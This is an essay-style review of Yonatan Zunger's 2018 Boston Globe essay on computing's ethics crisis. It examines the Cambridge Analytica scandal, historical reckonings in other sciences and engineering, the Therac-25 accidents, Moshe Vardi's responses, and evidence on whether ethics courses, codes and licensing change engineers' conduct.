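# Yonatan Zunger's 2018 essay "Computer science faces an ethics crisis"

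## The essay and the scandal that prompted it

*Computer science faces an ethics crisis. The Cambridge Analytica scandal proves it* is an essay by Yonatan Zunger, published in the Boston Globe on 22 March 2018. Zunger began his career as a physicist, became a distinguished engineer (a very senior technical rank) in security and privacy at Google, and had moved to a startup called Humu by the time the essay appeared. He argues that other technical fields began to take the harm they can do seriously only after a disaster or abuse forced them to, and that computing had not yet had such a "reckoning". He wanted computing to change before it had one, by putting safety at the centre of design, training engineers accordingly, and adopting professional rules enforceable by penalties.

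### What Cambridge Analytica did

The essay came out five days after the New York Times and the Observer in London broke the story of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Christopher Wylie, a former employee, told the Observer that the firm had taken Facebook users' data without authorisation and used it to profile American voters and target them with personalised political advertisements.

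The most detailed account of how the scheme worked is *Opinion of the Commission*, a US Federal Trade Commission decision written by Commissioner Noah Phillips in December 2019. Cambridge Analytica had gone bankrupt and never answered the complaint, so the Commission accepted the facts as undisputed, and they were never tested at a trial. Researchers at the University of Cambridge had reported that the pages a person "likes" on Facebook predict that person's scores on five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Cambridge Analytica wanted such scores for American voters. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the university, already had a Facebook app that could gather the likes. He founded a company, Global Science Research, which signed a contract with Cambridge Analytica's affiliate SCL Elections in June 2014.

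Survey firms then recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions and give the app access to their Facebook profiles. Kogan used their answers and likes to train a model that could estimate personality from likes alone. The app also collected the names, birthdates, locations and likes of each participant's Facebook friends. Because the model needed only likes, it could score these friends too, though they had never answered the questions or used the app. Kogan and the firm matched the scores to voter records. About half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data, so the app began to promise that it would not download their names or "any other identifiable information". It still collected their Facebook user IDs, each of which leads to a profile.

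The first version of Facebook's Graph API, the interface through which outside apps requested data, offered friends' data as an ordinary feature, so nobody had to break in to get it. Katie Harbath, who worked at Facebook during the scandal, traces Cambridge Analytica's methods back to the interface's 2010 launch in the Bipartisan Policy Center's *History of the Cambridge Analytica Controversy*. In April 2014 Facebook announced a second version that would end apps' access to friends' data, but it gave existing apps, including Kogan's, a year to move over. According to the Information Commissioner's Office, or ICO (2020), Britain's data protection regulator, Kogan applied on 6 May 2014 to keep the wider access beyond that year. Facebook refused because the request would have breached its terms, but it left his app connected. The surveys ran that summer. The permissions covering friends' data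 lapsed on 30 April 2015 for every app still on the old version, as App Developer Magazine reported at the time.

Estimates of how many people were affected differ partly because they count different groups. Zunger's figure of 50 million was the one in the first news reports. On 4 April 2018, Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, raised it to "up to 87 million people", mostly in the United States, as DW reported in *Facebook says more users suffered data breaches*. According to Fortune (2018), Facebook had added up all the unique friends of the roughly 270,000 people who used the app, so 87 million is closer to an upper limit than an exact count. Cambridge Analytica responded that it had licensed data on 30 million people. The ICO's findings largely reconcile the two figures. The regulator cites Facebook's 87 million for everyone whose data the app collected worldwide, and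 estimates that Kogan passed on the data of about 30 million American voters.

### From thread to newspaper

Zunger first made the argument on Twitter, in reaction to the Wylie interview. *Will computer science have an ethical reckoning?*, a post on Observer columnist John Naughton's blog Memex, preserves the tweets in order. Zunger wrote that computer science "is a field which hasn't yet encountered consequences". He said chemistry had encountered them with dynamite and then poison gas, and physics with the atomic bomb. He added that biology had long frightened him because it had never had such a moment, and that computing now frightened him more.

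Readers objected that biology had had several reckonings. In a postscript, Zunger conceded the point about eugenics and added the bridge collapses of the late nineteenth century. In the Globe text, he thanks "many Twitter readers" for a longer list: eugenics for human biology, the Tuskegee syphilis study and the drug thalidomide for medicine, and failures of buildings, bridges and dams for civil engineering. The original thread had exempted both biology and computing, but in the essay computing is the only exception among six fields. The correction makes the contrast starker, but it also shows how provisional the history was, since one of its larger entries had been listed as an exception a few days before.

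Zunger's remedy changed more than his account of the history between the thread and the essay. In the thread, he tells individual programmers to read Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb and to think like site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running and rehearse for outages, but to include "bad actors using the systems you're building" in their list of failures. The essay introduces codes of ethics and licensing, which the thread doesn't mention.

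1. Computing is a branch of engineering. It builds systems for other people to use, and those systems are becoming as central to life as roads and bridges.
2. Other fields once saw mostly the good they could do. Disasters and abuses changed them, and changed how newcomers learn the work.
3. Computing has had events that might have done the same, such as the Therac-25 radiation machines, whose faulty software killed three people by Zunger's count, and IBM's part in the Holocaust. They did not. Software engineers still treat safety and ethics as specialities, and executives rush products out in the belief that nobody will hold them to account.
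4. So the field needs safety as a principal concern at every stage of design, an education that equips engineers for it, and enforceable rules of conduct. Industry, universities, investors, engineers and the public would have to agree on those rules together.
5. If the field does nothing, the public will lose trust in technology, regulators will step in, and computing may meet "its own bridge collapse — or worse, its own Hiroshima".

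Zunger's argument is more qualified than his title suggests. He does not want every program built to one standard, since "nobody expects a tent to be built like a skyscraper". He grants that no profession's safeguards prevent all lapses or settle which choices are right; physicists still argue over military research. He does not choose a single model for enforcement, but mentions institutional review boards (committees that must approve research on human subjects before it starts), the certification of senior engineers who oversee public projects, and the licensing of doctors and lawyers. He says computing would have to combine these and invent something of its own. He also asks for diversity among the people who write the rules, because software failures affect people differently depending on their race, gender, class, geography and disability.

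If the argument has a gap, it is between steps 2 and 4. Zunger says physics and chemistry changed without dedicated ethics courses, through stories and arguments that students pick up from their first days. This supports changing the culture of computing, but the case for enforceable rules has to rest on other examples, mainly engineering and medicine.

### Was it a weapon, and did it work?

Zunger begins the essay by writing that "Cambridge Analytica built a weapon", and he says it "worked exactly as intended". The evidence supports him on intent, though whether the weapon worked is a separate question. The firm and its affiliate spent more than $500,000 on the app and the analysis, wrote some of the survey questions themselves, and wanted to use the results to target voters.

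The ICO seized 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and tried to reconstruct what the firm had done with the data. Most of the firm's modelling used free, widely available software libraries, and the investigators saw no proprietary technology in it. The models had some success with people whose data had been used to train them, but the ICO judged that they were probably much less accurate for anyone else. The firm had advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which was apparently an exaggeration, and its own staff worried in internal messages about the gap between such claims and its actual work. The regulator suspected that Kogan's data had played some part in campaigning for the 2016 election, but could not establish which data, if any, was used in which part of a campaign. It found that the firm had no involvement in the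 Brexit referendum beyond early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party.

Some newspapers wrongly reported this as an acquittal. Byline Times (2020) complained that the document was a letter of limited scope and that pro-Brexit figures had spun it as proof that nothing wrong had happened. The letter describes data practices poor enough to have drawn further action had the firm stayed in business. It does not support the claim that the firm was effective. Nobody can now measure the firm's effect on the voters of 2016, so the best substitute is research on the method.

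That method has two steps. Software must infer personality from online traces, and a message fitted to that personality must then persuade better than an ordinary one. Perla, Maran and colleagues (2026), in *The (In)effectiveness of psychological targeting*, pooled 41 studies of both steps from marketing, psychology and computer science. Digital traces predicted only about 5% of the variation in personality, and tailored messages had negligible effects on behaviour. After controlling for flaws in design and evaluation, the authors found that the combined effect of the two steps was near zero. The outcomes concern consumers, so the result applies to voters only by analogy, though it is hard to see why a vote would be easier to shift than a purchase.

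The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a group around the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, showed people real political advertisements from Facebook and found that they rated an advertisement as more persuasive the more closely it matched their own level of openness to experience. The effect was small, but they argue that small effects add up. In their simulation, matching would move 2,490 more people in every 100,000 past the midpoint of a five-point scale for rating an advertisement, which is far short of changing their votes. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found the advantage again in three studies, at roughly 0.15 to 0.2 points on a similar scale, and a pop-up warning did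 almost nothing to remove it. They had recruited only people in the top or bottom 30% for openness, where a match should matter most. In both papers, the researchers knew each participant's openness from a questionnaire. Cambridge Analytica had to infer it from likes for nearly everyone in its database, and Perla and colleagues found little signal in that inference.

Conversational AI provides a further test of targeting, because a chatbot can tailor an entire argument to one listener. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with language models that tried to change their minds. Giving the model information about the person increased opinion change by 0.43 percentage points on average, and never by more than one point with any method. A model told simply to be as persuasive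 as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points, and one told to pile up facts and evidence moved it by 10.6. The tailoring used people's attitudes, demographics and politics, but not personality, which might in principle work better. Researchers have not settled the question. *Sensed but Not Told*, a November 2026 paper on persuasion by language models, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 beat human debaters once it had demographic facts about its opponent, as well as large studies in which targeting added little to a good generic message.

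This evidence supports at most about a small effect under favourable conditions, and perhaps none in the field. "Worked exactly as intended" was the firm's sales pitch, which Zunger and most of the press adopted.

Zunger objects to the design of the Graph API, which let one person's consent open the data of hundreds of others. His objection holds even if no advertisement changed a vote. He writes that the interface alarmed engineers from its launch in 2010 and that, if safety had come first, it "would likely never have seen the light of day". The second claim is a guess about what would have happened, but Mark Zuckerberg conceded much of its substance in April 2018 when he told reporters, according to KQED, that Facebook "didn't focus enough on preventing abuse". The grace year supports Zunger's case better than his own argument does. In the spring of 2014 Facebook understood the feature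 well enough to deny it to new apps, but it left the old ones connected through the months in which Kogan ran his surveys. Facebook's interface caused harm while working as intended, a description that fits Cambridge Analytica's personality scores much less well.

The scandal proves carelessness with data, but its central product may barely have worked, so it is weaker evidence that software can do catastrophic harm. This weakens the case for the essay's title. Kogan is also an awkward example for an essay about untrained programmers. He was a psychologist, from a field that Zunger credits with strong review boards, and he did this work through a private company, separately from his university post.

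### First responses

Naughton discussed the essay in his Observer column and excerpted the column in Memex's *The ethics of working for surveillance capitalists*. Taking the claim of a weapon at face value, he likened the Cambridge researchers behind the personality work to the nuclear physicists of the 1930s, and he asked what the engineers at Facebook and Google thought they were working 70-hour weeks for. Quartz wrote of computing's "A-Bomb moment" but argued that rules from the top would not be enough, because many coders are self-taught and distrust attempts to push them towards consensus. On 23 March the computer scientist Dave Farber sent the essay to his mailing list. The next day the internet activist John Gilmore (2018) replied, in *Re Computer science faces an ethics crisis*, with a passage from a talk that John Perry Barlow had given to systems programmers 24 years earlier. Barlow's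 listeners used to protest that they designed bus architecture and were not social philosophers. He told them that the job fell to them as programmers because social philosophers would not understand bus architecture for a while either.

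## The comparison with chemistry, physics, medicine and civil engineering

Zunger gives each older field a sentence or two of history and credits it with a reform: a habit of discussion in physics and chemistry, codes and licences in engineering and medicine, and review boards in human biology. The history is messier than this, because legislators made most of the binding changes, often in fields that already had a code of ethics, and American chemists spent decades opposing binding changes in their own field.

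### Dynamite and poison gas

According to Zunger, horror at the consequences of dynamite led Alfred Nobel to leave his fortune to the prizes. In the popular version of the story, a newspaper printed Nobel's obituary by mistake and called him a merchant of death. Evan Andrews, writing for History.com, notes that historians have never found an original copy. Peter Nobel (2001), in *Alfred Bernhard Nobel and the Peace Prize*, finds no evidence of a bad conscience, though he allows that nobody can rule it out. (He is a descendant of Alfred's brother, so not a neutral party.)

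Nobel developed dynamite for civilian work such as tunnelling, and his military inventions came later. In 1887 he applied for a patent on ballistite, a nearly smokeless powder for guns, and in 1894 he bought the Bofors gun factory, a year before he signed his final will. He believed that sufficiently destructive weapons would deter war, and told the peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might end war sooner than her congresses. The Nobel Peace Center, in *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize*, credits her with the peace prize, while Peter Nobel points out that Alfred was a pacifist before they met. Both accounts make horror at dynamite an unlikely motive for the prize.

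Zunger's second case is Clara Immerwahr, a chemist married to Fritz Haber, who led Germany's gas programme. She killed herself on the night of 1 May 1915, and Haber left for the Eastern Front the next evening, so Zunger has the timing roughly right, though the first chlorine attack had already taken place at Ypres, in the west, on 22 April. He implies she died in protest, but Friedrich and Hoffmann (2017), in *Clara Immerwahr*, found little evidence for that. Most of the testimony comes from interviews some forty years later, and it conflicts. The physicist James Franck thought the gas work had surely played a part. But Edith Hahn and Lise Meitner, who knew the couple and wrote within days of the death, pointed to an unhappy marriage, and the headmaster of her son's school remembered Immerwahr coming to tell him of the success at Ypres. Friedrich and Hoffmann trace her reputation as an outspoken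 pacifist largely to a 1993 biography.

Whatever she felt, her profession did not turn against gas warfare. Haber received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for 1918. In the United States, at least 500 members of the American Chemical Society had served in the army's wartime gas service. In August 1925 the society's council opposed the Geneva Protocol, the new treaty banning the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons in war. The society lobbied senators, arguing that gas was more humane than the alternatives, and in December 1926 the State Department withdrew the treaty from the Senate.

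The society reversed its position in September 1970, as its president, Alan Nixon (1973), recounted in a letter to Senator William Fulbright. President Richard Nixon had already asked the Senate to ratify the treaty, so the society was following the government. It went further than the president in 1973, when it opposed his reading of the treaty as allowing tear gas and herbicides. If poison gas was chemistry's reckoning, the largest body of American chemists took 55 years to support the ban. The inspections that helped enforce the ban came from another treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

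### The bomb

Physics fits the essay much better, although physicists' activism began before Hiroshima. In June 1945 Franck, who later spoke about Immerwahr, chaired a committee of scientists in Chicago that urged the US government not to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. In July Leo Szilard gathered about 70 signatures for a petition to the president. Neither effort stopped the bombing. After the war, scientists from the Manhattan Project formed a federation and lobbied Congress for civilian control of atomic energy, which Congress established in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946.

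Zunger relies on his own time as a graduate student to show how the training of physicists changed. One of his professors told stories about the House Un-American Activities Committee and the anti-war movement, and another spoke indirectly about classified work on nuclear weapons. This is good evidence that the culture existed in at least one department, but weaker evidence that the bomb created it. Zunger himself says that many physicists began to avoid military problems after the McCarthy hearings and the Vietnam War, which would mean that the shift came a decade or more after Hiroshima and that politics caused much of it.

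### Tuskegee and thalidomide

The US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study in 1932. Its doctors followed about 400 Black men in Alabama who had syphilis, hid the diagnosis from them, and kept them from getting penicillin after it became the standard treatment in the 1940s. They did this even though medicine had codes of ethics. The American Medical Association had adopted one in 1847, and the judges at the Nuremberg doctors' trial had set out the principle of voluntary consent in 1947. In 1966 the Public Health Service began to require committee review of the research it funded elsewhere, but it continued its own study in Alabama.

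Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected internally for years before he took the story to the press. The Associated Press published it in July 1972. Review boards existed before the scandal, but two years after it Congress passed the National Research Act, which required them at institutions seeking federal money for research on people. Buxtun's conscience mattered a great deal, but the profession's formal rules had not helped the men in the study.

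Zunger attributes such boards to human biology, which he says had its reckoning over eugenics. The link between eugenics and the boards is loose. Eugenics is also an awkward example for anyone who trusts legislation to reform a field, because about thirty American states passed laws allowing the sterilisation of people whom officials judged unfit, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's in 1927.

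The law worked much better in the case of thalidomide. The drug, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused malformed limbs and other defects in roughly 10,000 children worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept it off the American market by repeatedly asking the applicant for better evidence of safety. She had the power to do so under a 1938 law that Congress had passed after a poisonous medicine killed about a hundred people. In 1962 the thalidomide disaster supplied the votes for a stalled bill that had been drafted for other reasons. Its sponsor, Senator Estes Kefauver, had spent years investigating the drug industry, chiefly over prices. The resulting act required manufacturers to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and required researchers to seek consent from trial participants. Proof of effectiveness would not have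 stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative.

Medicine doesn't fit Zunger's order of events, in which the reckoning came first and the codes and licences followed. American doctors had already been licensed since the nineteenth century.

### Dams and a school

Wyoming passed the first American licence law for engineers in 1907 because untrained people were drawing up the surveys for water-rights claims, not in response to a structural collapse. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a code of ethics in 1914.

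In civil engineering, regulation closely followed disasters. The St Francis Dam, which Los Angeles had built under its self-taught chief engineer William Mulholland, failed in March 1928 and killed more than 400 people. California responded in 1929 with a law putting dams under state supervision and another requiring civil engineers to register. In March 1937 a gas explosion at a school in New London, Texas, killed about 300 pupils and teachers. Within months the state began licensing engineers and required gas companies to add a warning smell to their gas. In both states, engineers already had a voluntary code before the disaster led to compulsory rules. Of Zunger's examples, civil engineering comes closest to what he wants for computing, and it supports the part of his proposal about penalties more than the part about culture.

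The state can also revoke an engineer's licence. In 1981 two walkways fell in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City and killed 114 people. Missouri later revoked the licences of two engineers responsible for the structural design.

### Had computing escaped its consequences?

The Therac-25 accidents began four years after the walkways fell. The machine, made by the Canadian state-owned company AECL, treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987.

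The best understood of these accidents happened at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas. An operator typed "x" for X-rays instead of "e" for electrons, then went back to correct it. The software took about eight seconds to set the machine's magnets and could miss a correction made quickly enough. X-ray treatment needs about a hundred times the current of electron treatment because a metal target and a filter sit in the beam's path. The turntable was set for electrons, so those parts were out of the way and the patient received a concentrated beam. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose far below the prescribed one. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed. The patient died five months later. A second man died three weeks after the same error at the same hospital.

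Zunger's count of three deaths is defensible. The third person to die was a patient in Yakima, Washington, who already had terminal cancer but died in April 1987 of complications from his radiation overdose. A fourth patient, in Hamilton, Ontario, died of her cancer, and the autopsy noted that she would have needed a hip replacement because of the radiation had she lived.

AECL's previous model, the Therac-20, had the same software fault, but the fault only blew fuses because separate circuits stopped the beam. AECL left many of the hardware safeguards out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, and its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors. The hospital's physicist said that after the first Tyler accident, AECL staff told him they knew of no other overdoses, though the company had investigated the one in Hamilton months before.

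The consequences in the Therac-25 case fell on a company and its product. The FDA declared the machine defective in May 1986, AECL had to redesign it with hardware safeguards, and patients sued. A single programmer had written the software over several years, and he left AECL in 1986. In one of the lawsuits, no AECL employee whom the lawyers questioned could say what education or experience he had. He had no licence that could be revoked. If Zunger means consequences for practitioners, the Therac-25 case strongly supports his claim.

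Leveson (2017), in *The Therac-25*, revisited the case a few months before the Globe essay. She judged the FDA's first response impressive and its later follow-through weak. She wrote that overdoses of this type still happened, and that engineers still replaced physical safeguards with software and assumed code that had been safe in one machine would be safe in another. She wanted practitioners to be better educated in engineering for safety, which is close to Zunger's request. Her example of successful reform, though, fits none of his models. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, the US Navy set up a safety programme that accepts only verifiable evidence and bars estimates of future probabilities. It had lost a submarine every three years on average before then, and it lost none covered by the programme in the next 54 years. The navy did this with compulsory rules inside one organisation,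 and did not need a licence or a new law for individual engineers.

IBM's part in the Holocaust fits the comparison less easily. Its German subsidiary, Dehomag, supplied the Nazi state with punch-card machines, including for the censuses of 1933 and 1939. In a 2001 book, the journalist Edwin Black argued that IBM's headquarters knowingly profited from the persecution, and historians have disputed how much the machines contributed to finding and deporting victims. Computer science did not yet exist as a discipline, so it could hardly have had an ethical reckoning then. Computer scientists could later have taught this as part of their field's history, as chemists teach their students about Haber, but they mostly did not.

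Some people in computing had been asking Zunger's questions since the 1940s. In January 1947 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published a letter refusing to give a missile researcher a copy of his wartime work, and cited the experience of the atomic scientists. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the field's main professional society, adopted guidelines for professional conduct in 1966 and a fuller code in 1972. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers even if computers can do them. In the 1980s Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility campaigned against trusting software with nuclear defence.

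Zunger mentions none of this. Including it would have made his argument more accurate and probably stronger, because computing had dissenters and codes of ethics for half a century and programmers could still ignore both, just as the doctors at Tuskegee could.

### Vardi's objection, and his change of mind

If the older fields relied mainly on statutes, computing might need a statute rather than ethics. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University and former editor of the ACM's magazine, argued roughly this in January 2019. In *Are We Having An Ethical Crisis in Computing?*, he took the car as his model. The Ford Model T went into production in 1908, and crashes now kill more than a million people a year, but the fatality rate has been falling for a century. Safer cars and roads, driving licences and drunk-driving laws brought it down, not ethics training for drivers. He concluded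 that computing had "a public policy crisis".

Vardi's analogy is odd because it applies ethics training to drivers, who use cars, whereas Zunger wants to train the people who design them. Engineers make cars and roads safer, and a driving licence is a revocable permit, a form of enforcement that Zunger considers for computing. Vardi is more convincing about money. Collecting personal data to sell advertising was legal in many countries and enormously profitable, and he thought it unreasonable to expect companies to give it up over ethical qualms. He accepts that ethics lies behind law, but argues that although people find the trade in human organs repugnant, it takes a ban to stop it. He answered the complaint that regulation chills innovation by saying that its whole point is to chill certain kinds of innovation.

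Zunger had already answered much of this in April 2018, when NPR asked him whether federal regulation was the solution. According to WFAE's transcript, *The Ethics Of Tech*, he said that regulation has a place if legislators handle it carefully. He noted that everyone likes building codes, but nobody wants elected representatives to choose the insulation for a garage. He thought society should set the goals, through regulation and other compulsory mechanisms such as ethics standards or review boards, and people who understand the field should work out how to meet them. He also wanted those people involved from the first day of a project, because an objector who arrives just before launch will lose to the business case.

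The two men largely agree that binding rules are needed, but they disagree on whether law is enough. The history modestly supports Zunger here. Kelsey could block thalidomide because a statute gave her the power, but she also had to know which evidence was missing. Without the statute, her knowledge would have had about as little effect as the Chicago scientists' report.

Vardi moved towards Zunger's position in stages. By March 2022 he was calling the data business legal but unethical, in a column quoted in theodp's (2022) Slashdot post *ACM, Ethics, and Corporate Behavior*. The abstract of Vardi's (2024) talk *How to Be An Ethical Technologist* says that we should expect ethical conduct from people and not from corporations or machines. In December 2024 he retracted his earlier view in *I Was Wrong about the Ethics Crisis*. He still thought he had been right to call for laws and regulation,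 but now believed that computing had an ethics crisis as well.

One reason he gives is that his anxiety about the harm computing does had grown over five years of writing columns about corporate power and polarisation. The other is that he had come to think employees of the big technology companies were not asking themselves whether they should work there. His own answer is "It depends". His main example is Uber under Travis Kalanick, where he says many employees knew of the company's misconduct and stayed. A whistleblower leaked more than 124,000 files to the Guardian, but not until 2022. He presents his view of what technology workers think about as a belief, and offers no survey or other measure of it. He has changed his diagnosis, but the column contains no new evidence that an appeal to conscience would change an industry.

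In both columns, Vardi quotes only the Globe essay's headline, adding an exclamation mark. He attributes it to the newspaper without naming Zunger, and doesn't discuss the comparison with other fields or the proposals for enforcement. This is a pity, because his later position is close to Zunger's 2018 position.

Two readers objected under the second column. One, who had spent 17 years at Google before moving to Meta, wrote that these companies are not monocultures and that people inside them work on user safety and legal compliance. This reader also defended advertising, which had paid for penny newspapers and broadcasting, and feared that attacks on it would push good information behind paywalls. The other thought it unfair to blame individual workers, who have few options when their values conflict with their employers' demands. The best argument for penalties in Zunger's essay is also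 a reply to that complaint. If breaking the rules would end an engineer's career, an employer could not easily replace an engineer who refuses with one who will comply.

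## Ethics training, codes and licences: would they work?

Zunger defends penalties more as a source of bargaining power for engineers than as a way to improve their character. Suppose a manager tells an engineer to make an app collect data that the company has promised users not to collect. Without penalties, an engineer who refuses may lose the job and will protect nobody, because the manager can give the task to a colleague. With penalties, the colleague and any new recruit have the same reason to refuse. Rival firms hire from the same pool of engineers under the same rules, so a company that drops the feature need not fear that a competitor will offer it. Zunger makes this argument in a few sentences, and only for systems of enforcement that are "well-built".

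### What it would take to refuse

An invented example shows how strong enforcement would have to be. An engineer will get a $50,000 bonus for complying with an employer's unethical request, but will lose a licence worth $2 million in future earnings if the licensing authority finds out. The expected loss exceeds the bonus once the chance of being caught is above 50,000 ÷ 2,000,000, or 2.5%. On these figures, an authority that caught one offender in twenty would be enough. If it caught one in ten, the employer would have to offer more than $200,000.

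The example favours Zunger's argument. An engineer who refuses may lose the job as well as the bonus, and if finding another one costs $100,000 in pay, the threshold rises to 7.5%. The licence is also worth only the difference between what the engineer would earn with it and without it, not the whole future salary. If a programmer who loses a licence can move to work that doesn't require one and earn only $200,000 less over a career, the original bonus is worth taking unless the chance of losing the licence exceeds 25%.

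The mechanism fails when an unlicensed person can do the work, since that person has no licence to lose and any bonus could be enough to persuade them. The same is true of a contractor abroad, whom the licensing authority cannot reach. A government can refuse to let anyone build a bridge on its territory without a licensed engineer's approval, but software written in one country can run in all the others. So the "well-built" system Zunger needs must include a law reserving certain work, or at least its approval, for licence holders, and some way of keeping out foreign products that ignore that law.

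A penalty also does nothing about an engineer who never notices that a request is wrong, which is where training comes in.

### Ethics inside technical courses

Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, took up Zunger's complaint that software engineers treat safety and ethics as "specialities". Her 2018 article for How We Get To Next, *What Our Tech Ethics Crisis Says About the State of Computer Science*, argued that universities help create this attitude. Accredited American computing degrees must cover ethics, but they usually do so in a separate class near the end, after students have spent years learning to be computer scientists. Fiesler compared software to a construction site, where other workers are still responsible for safety even though there are safety engineers. She wanted teachers to treat a failure to think through consequences like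 a failure to test the code, from the first programming course onwards.

The proposal dates from the early 1990s, when a group of experts funded by the National Science Foundation recommended building ethics into the core of the curriculum. The head of one computer science department wrote to the ACM's magazine to object that discussing the impact of computing "is not doing computer science". Fiesler also concedes that many of the people who would have to teach ethics know little about it.

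Harvard addressed this by bringing philosophers into its ordinary computing courses. In *Embedded EthiCS*, Grosz, Grant and colleagues (2018) describe the programme, which they began a year before the Cambridge Analytica story broke. They had noticed that even students committed to ethical reasoning lost sight of it once they were absorbed in a technical problem. A doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy therefore joins each course's staff, works with the lecturer to find an ethical problem in the material, leads one or two classes on it and designs an assignment. In the machine-learning course, students discussed an employer whose hiring procedure had a sound business reason but produced results that correlated with applicants' race. They then had to design a fairer hiring algorithm and defend their choices.

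In each of the pilot's 14 courses, more than 80% of students agreed that the sessions were interesting, which is encouraging but isn't evidence of what they did afterwards. Grosz and colleagues expected the effect to compound as students took more modules. Later studies by Diane Horton and colleagues, summarised in *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), give little support to this. One module raised students' self-reported interest in ethics and confidence in handling it. Further modules in the same semester didn't raise their confidence any more, and scores fell between semesters until a new module restored them.

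### Do the courses change anyone?

Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*, tried to measure the attitudes that ethics courses aim to shape. They recruited people with a computing education in the United States through an online survey platform, using 474 to refine a questionnaire and another 464 to test it. About 62% of the second group said they had completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism.

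The results below adjust for age, gender, ethnicity and whether the person was still a student. The coefficients are standardised, so 0 means no association and larger numbers mean a stronger association.

| What the scale measures | Association with having taken a course |
|---|---|
| Confidence in one's own ability to handle ethical issues | 0.30 |
| Belief that colleagues and employers respond to concerns | 0.27 |
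| Techno-solutionism, the belief that technology can solve any problem | 0.17 |
| Valuing ethics training | 0.11 |
| Valuing the perspectives of marginalised groups | 0.08 (not statistically significant) |

Based on the averages and spreads that Padiyath and colleagues report, the difference in confidence is about two-thirds of a point on a six-point scale, and the difference in techno-solutionism is about 0.4 of a point. People who had taken a course were more inclined to agree, for example, that the right techniques can always correct a biased dataset, which is close to the opposite of what most ethics teachers hope to convey.

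These results don't show that the courses caused the differences. Respondents answered only once, so their beliefs before the course are unknown, and people who choose such courses may differ from those who don't. An optimistic person might score high on nearly all of these scales. The yes-or-no question also didn't distinguish a full course in moral philosophy from a brief one on professional conduct. Of the 132 respondents who had met an ethical problem at work, those with higher scores on the two scales at the top of the table were more likely to say they had acted on it, for instance by talking to a manager. But speaking up and being listened to could easily have made them confident, rather than confidence leading them to speak up.

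Abdalla and colleagues asked 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States to rank what mattered in their job searches. Of the six named considerations, pay came first, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns came last at 5.01, well behind workplace culture at 4.09. Some respondents had applied to companies whose conduct conflicted with concerns they had expressed. When the researchers pointed this out, only 55% of these respondents said they were now less likely to apply.

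The study can't establish that ethics teaching failed, even though nearly all the respondents attended universities that require some. Its participants were volunteers recruited through departments and Reddit, too few to represent computing students in general, and there was no group without ethics teaching to compare them with. The researchers inferred the teaching from degree requirements, and 39 of the 129 respondents were in their first three years and may not have reached it yet. The researchers also checked the syllabuses of the six universities with the most respondents. Only one treated students as future workers with moral responsibilities of their own, and courses that never discuss choosing an employer are unlikely to affect where students choose to work.

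The students' reasons are more useful than the rankings for judging Zunger's argument. Many said that if they turned a job down, the company would hire someone else, and one expected the replacement to be an Indian worker on very low pay. Career-ending penalties are meant to remove this belief, but they might fail if companies can hire people the penalties don't cover. The students also underestimated how much their peers cared. Among those in their final year or just out of university, 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, but only 1% thought that most of their peers were. People who expect to refuse alone have little reason to try, so a binding rule could help even if it taught them nothing. It would have to be a strong rule to sway someone who would lose an entire salary by refusing, such as the student who was willing to "take an internship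 from Satan" to avoid homelessness.

### What happens when developers read the code

In July 2018, four months after the essay, the ACM published its first new code of ethics since 1992. The ACM is a computing society, and nobody needs to belong to it to write software, so expulsion is not much of a threat. Green (2021) writes in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* that neither the ACM nor the IEEE, the main society for electrical engineers, can meaningfully punish people who violate their codes. In the worked example, ACM membership would be a licence worth almost nothing.

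A code might still work by guiding people who want to do the right thing. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each participant imagined joining a company as a lead developer. The control group read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of the code, and could open the full text. All participants then faced 11 short dilemmas, mostly drawn from developers' online questions, and chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, they could copy source code to a personal drive to finish it at home, or stay late at the office.

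The code made no statistically significant difference to how either students or professionals answered any of the dilemmas. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only when it detected an official test. The published counts imply that 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to write such software, 21 who had been shown the code and 21 who had not.

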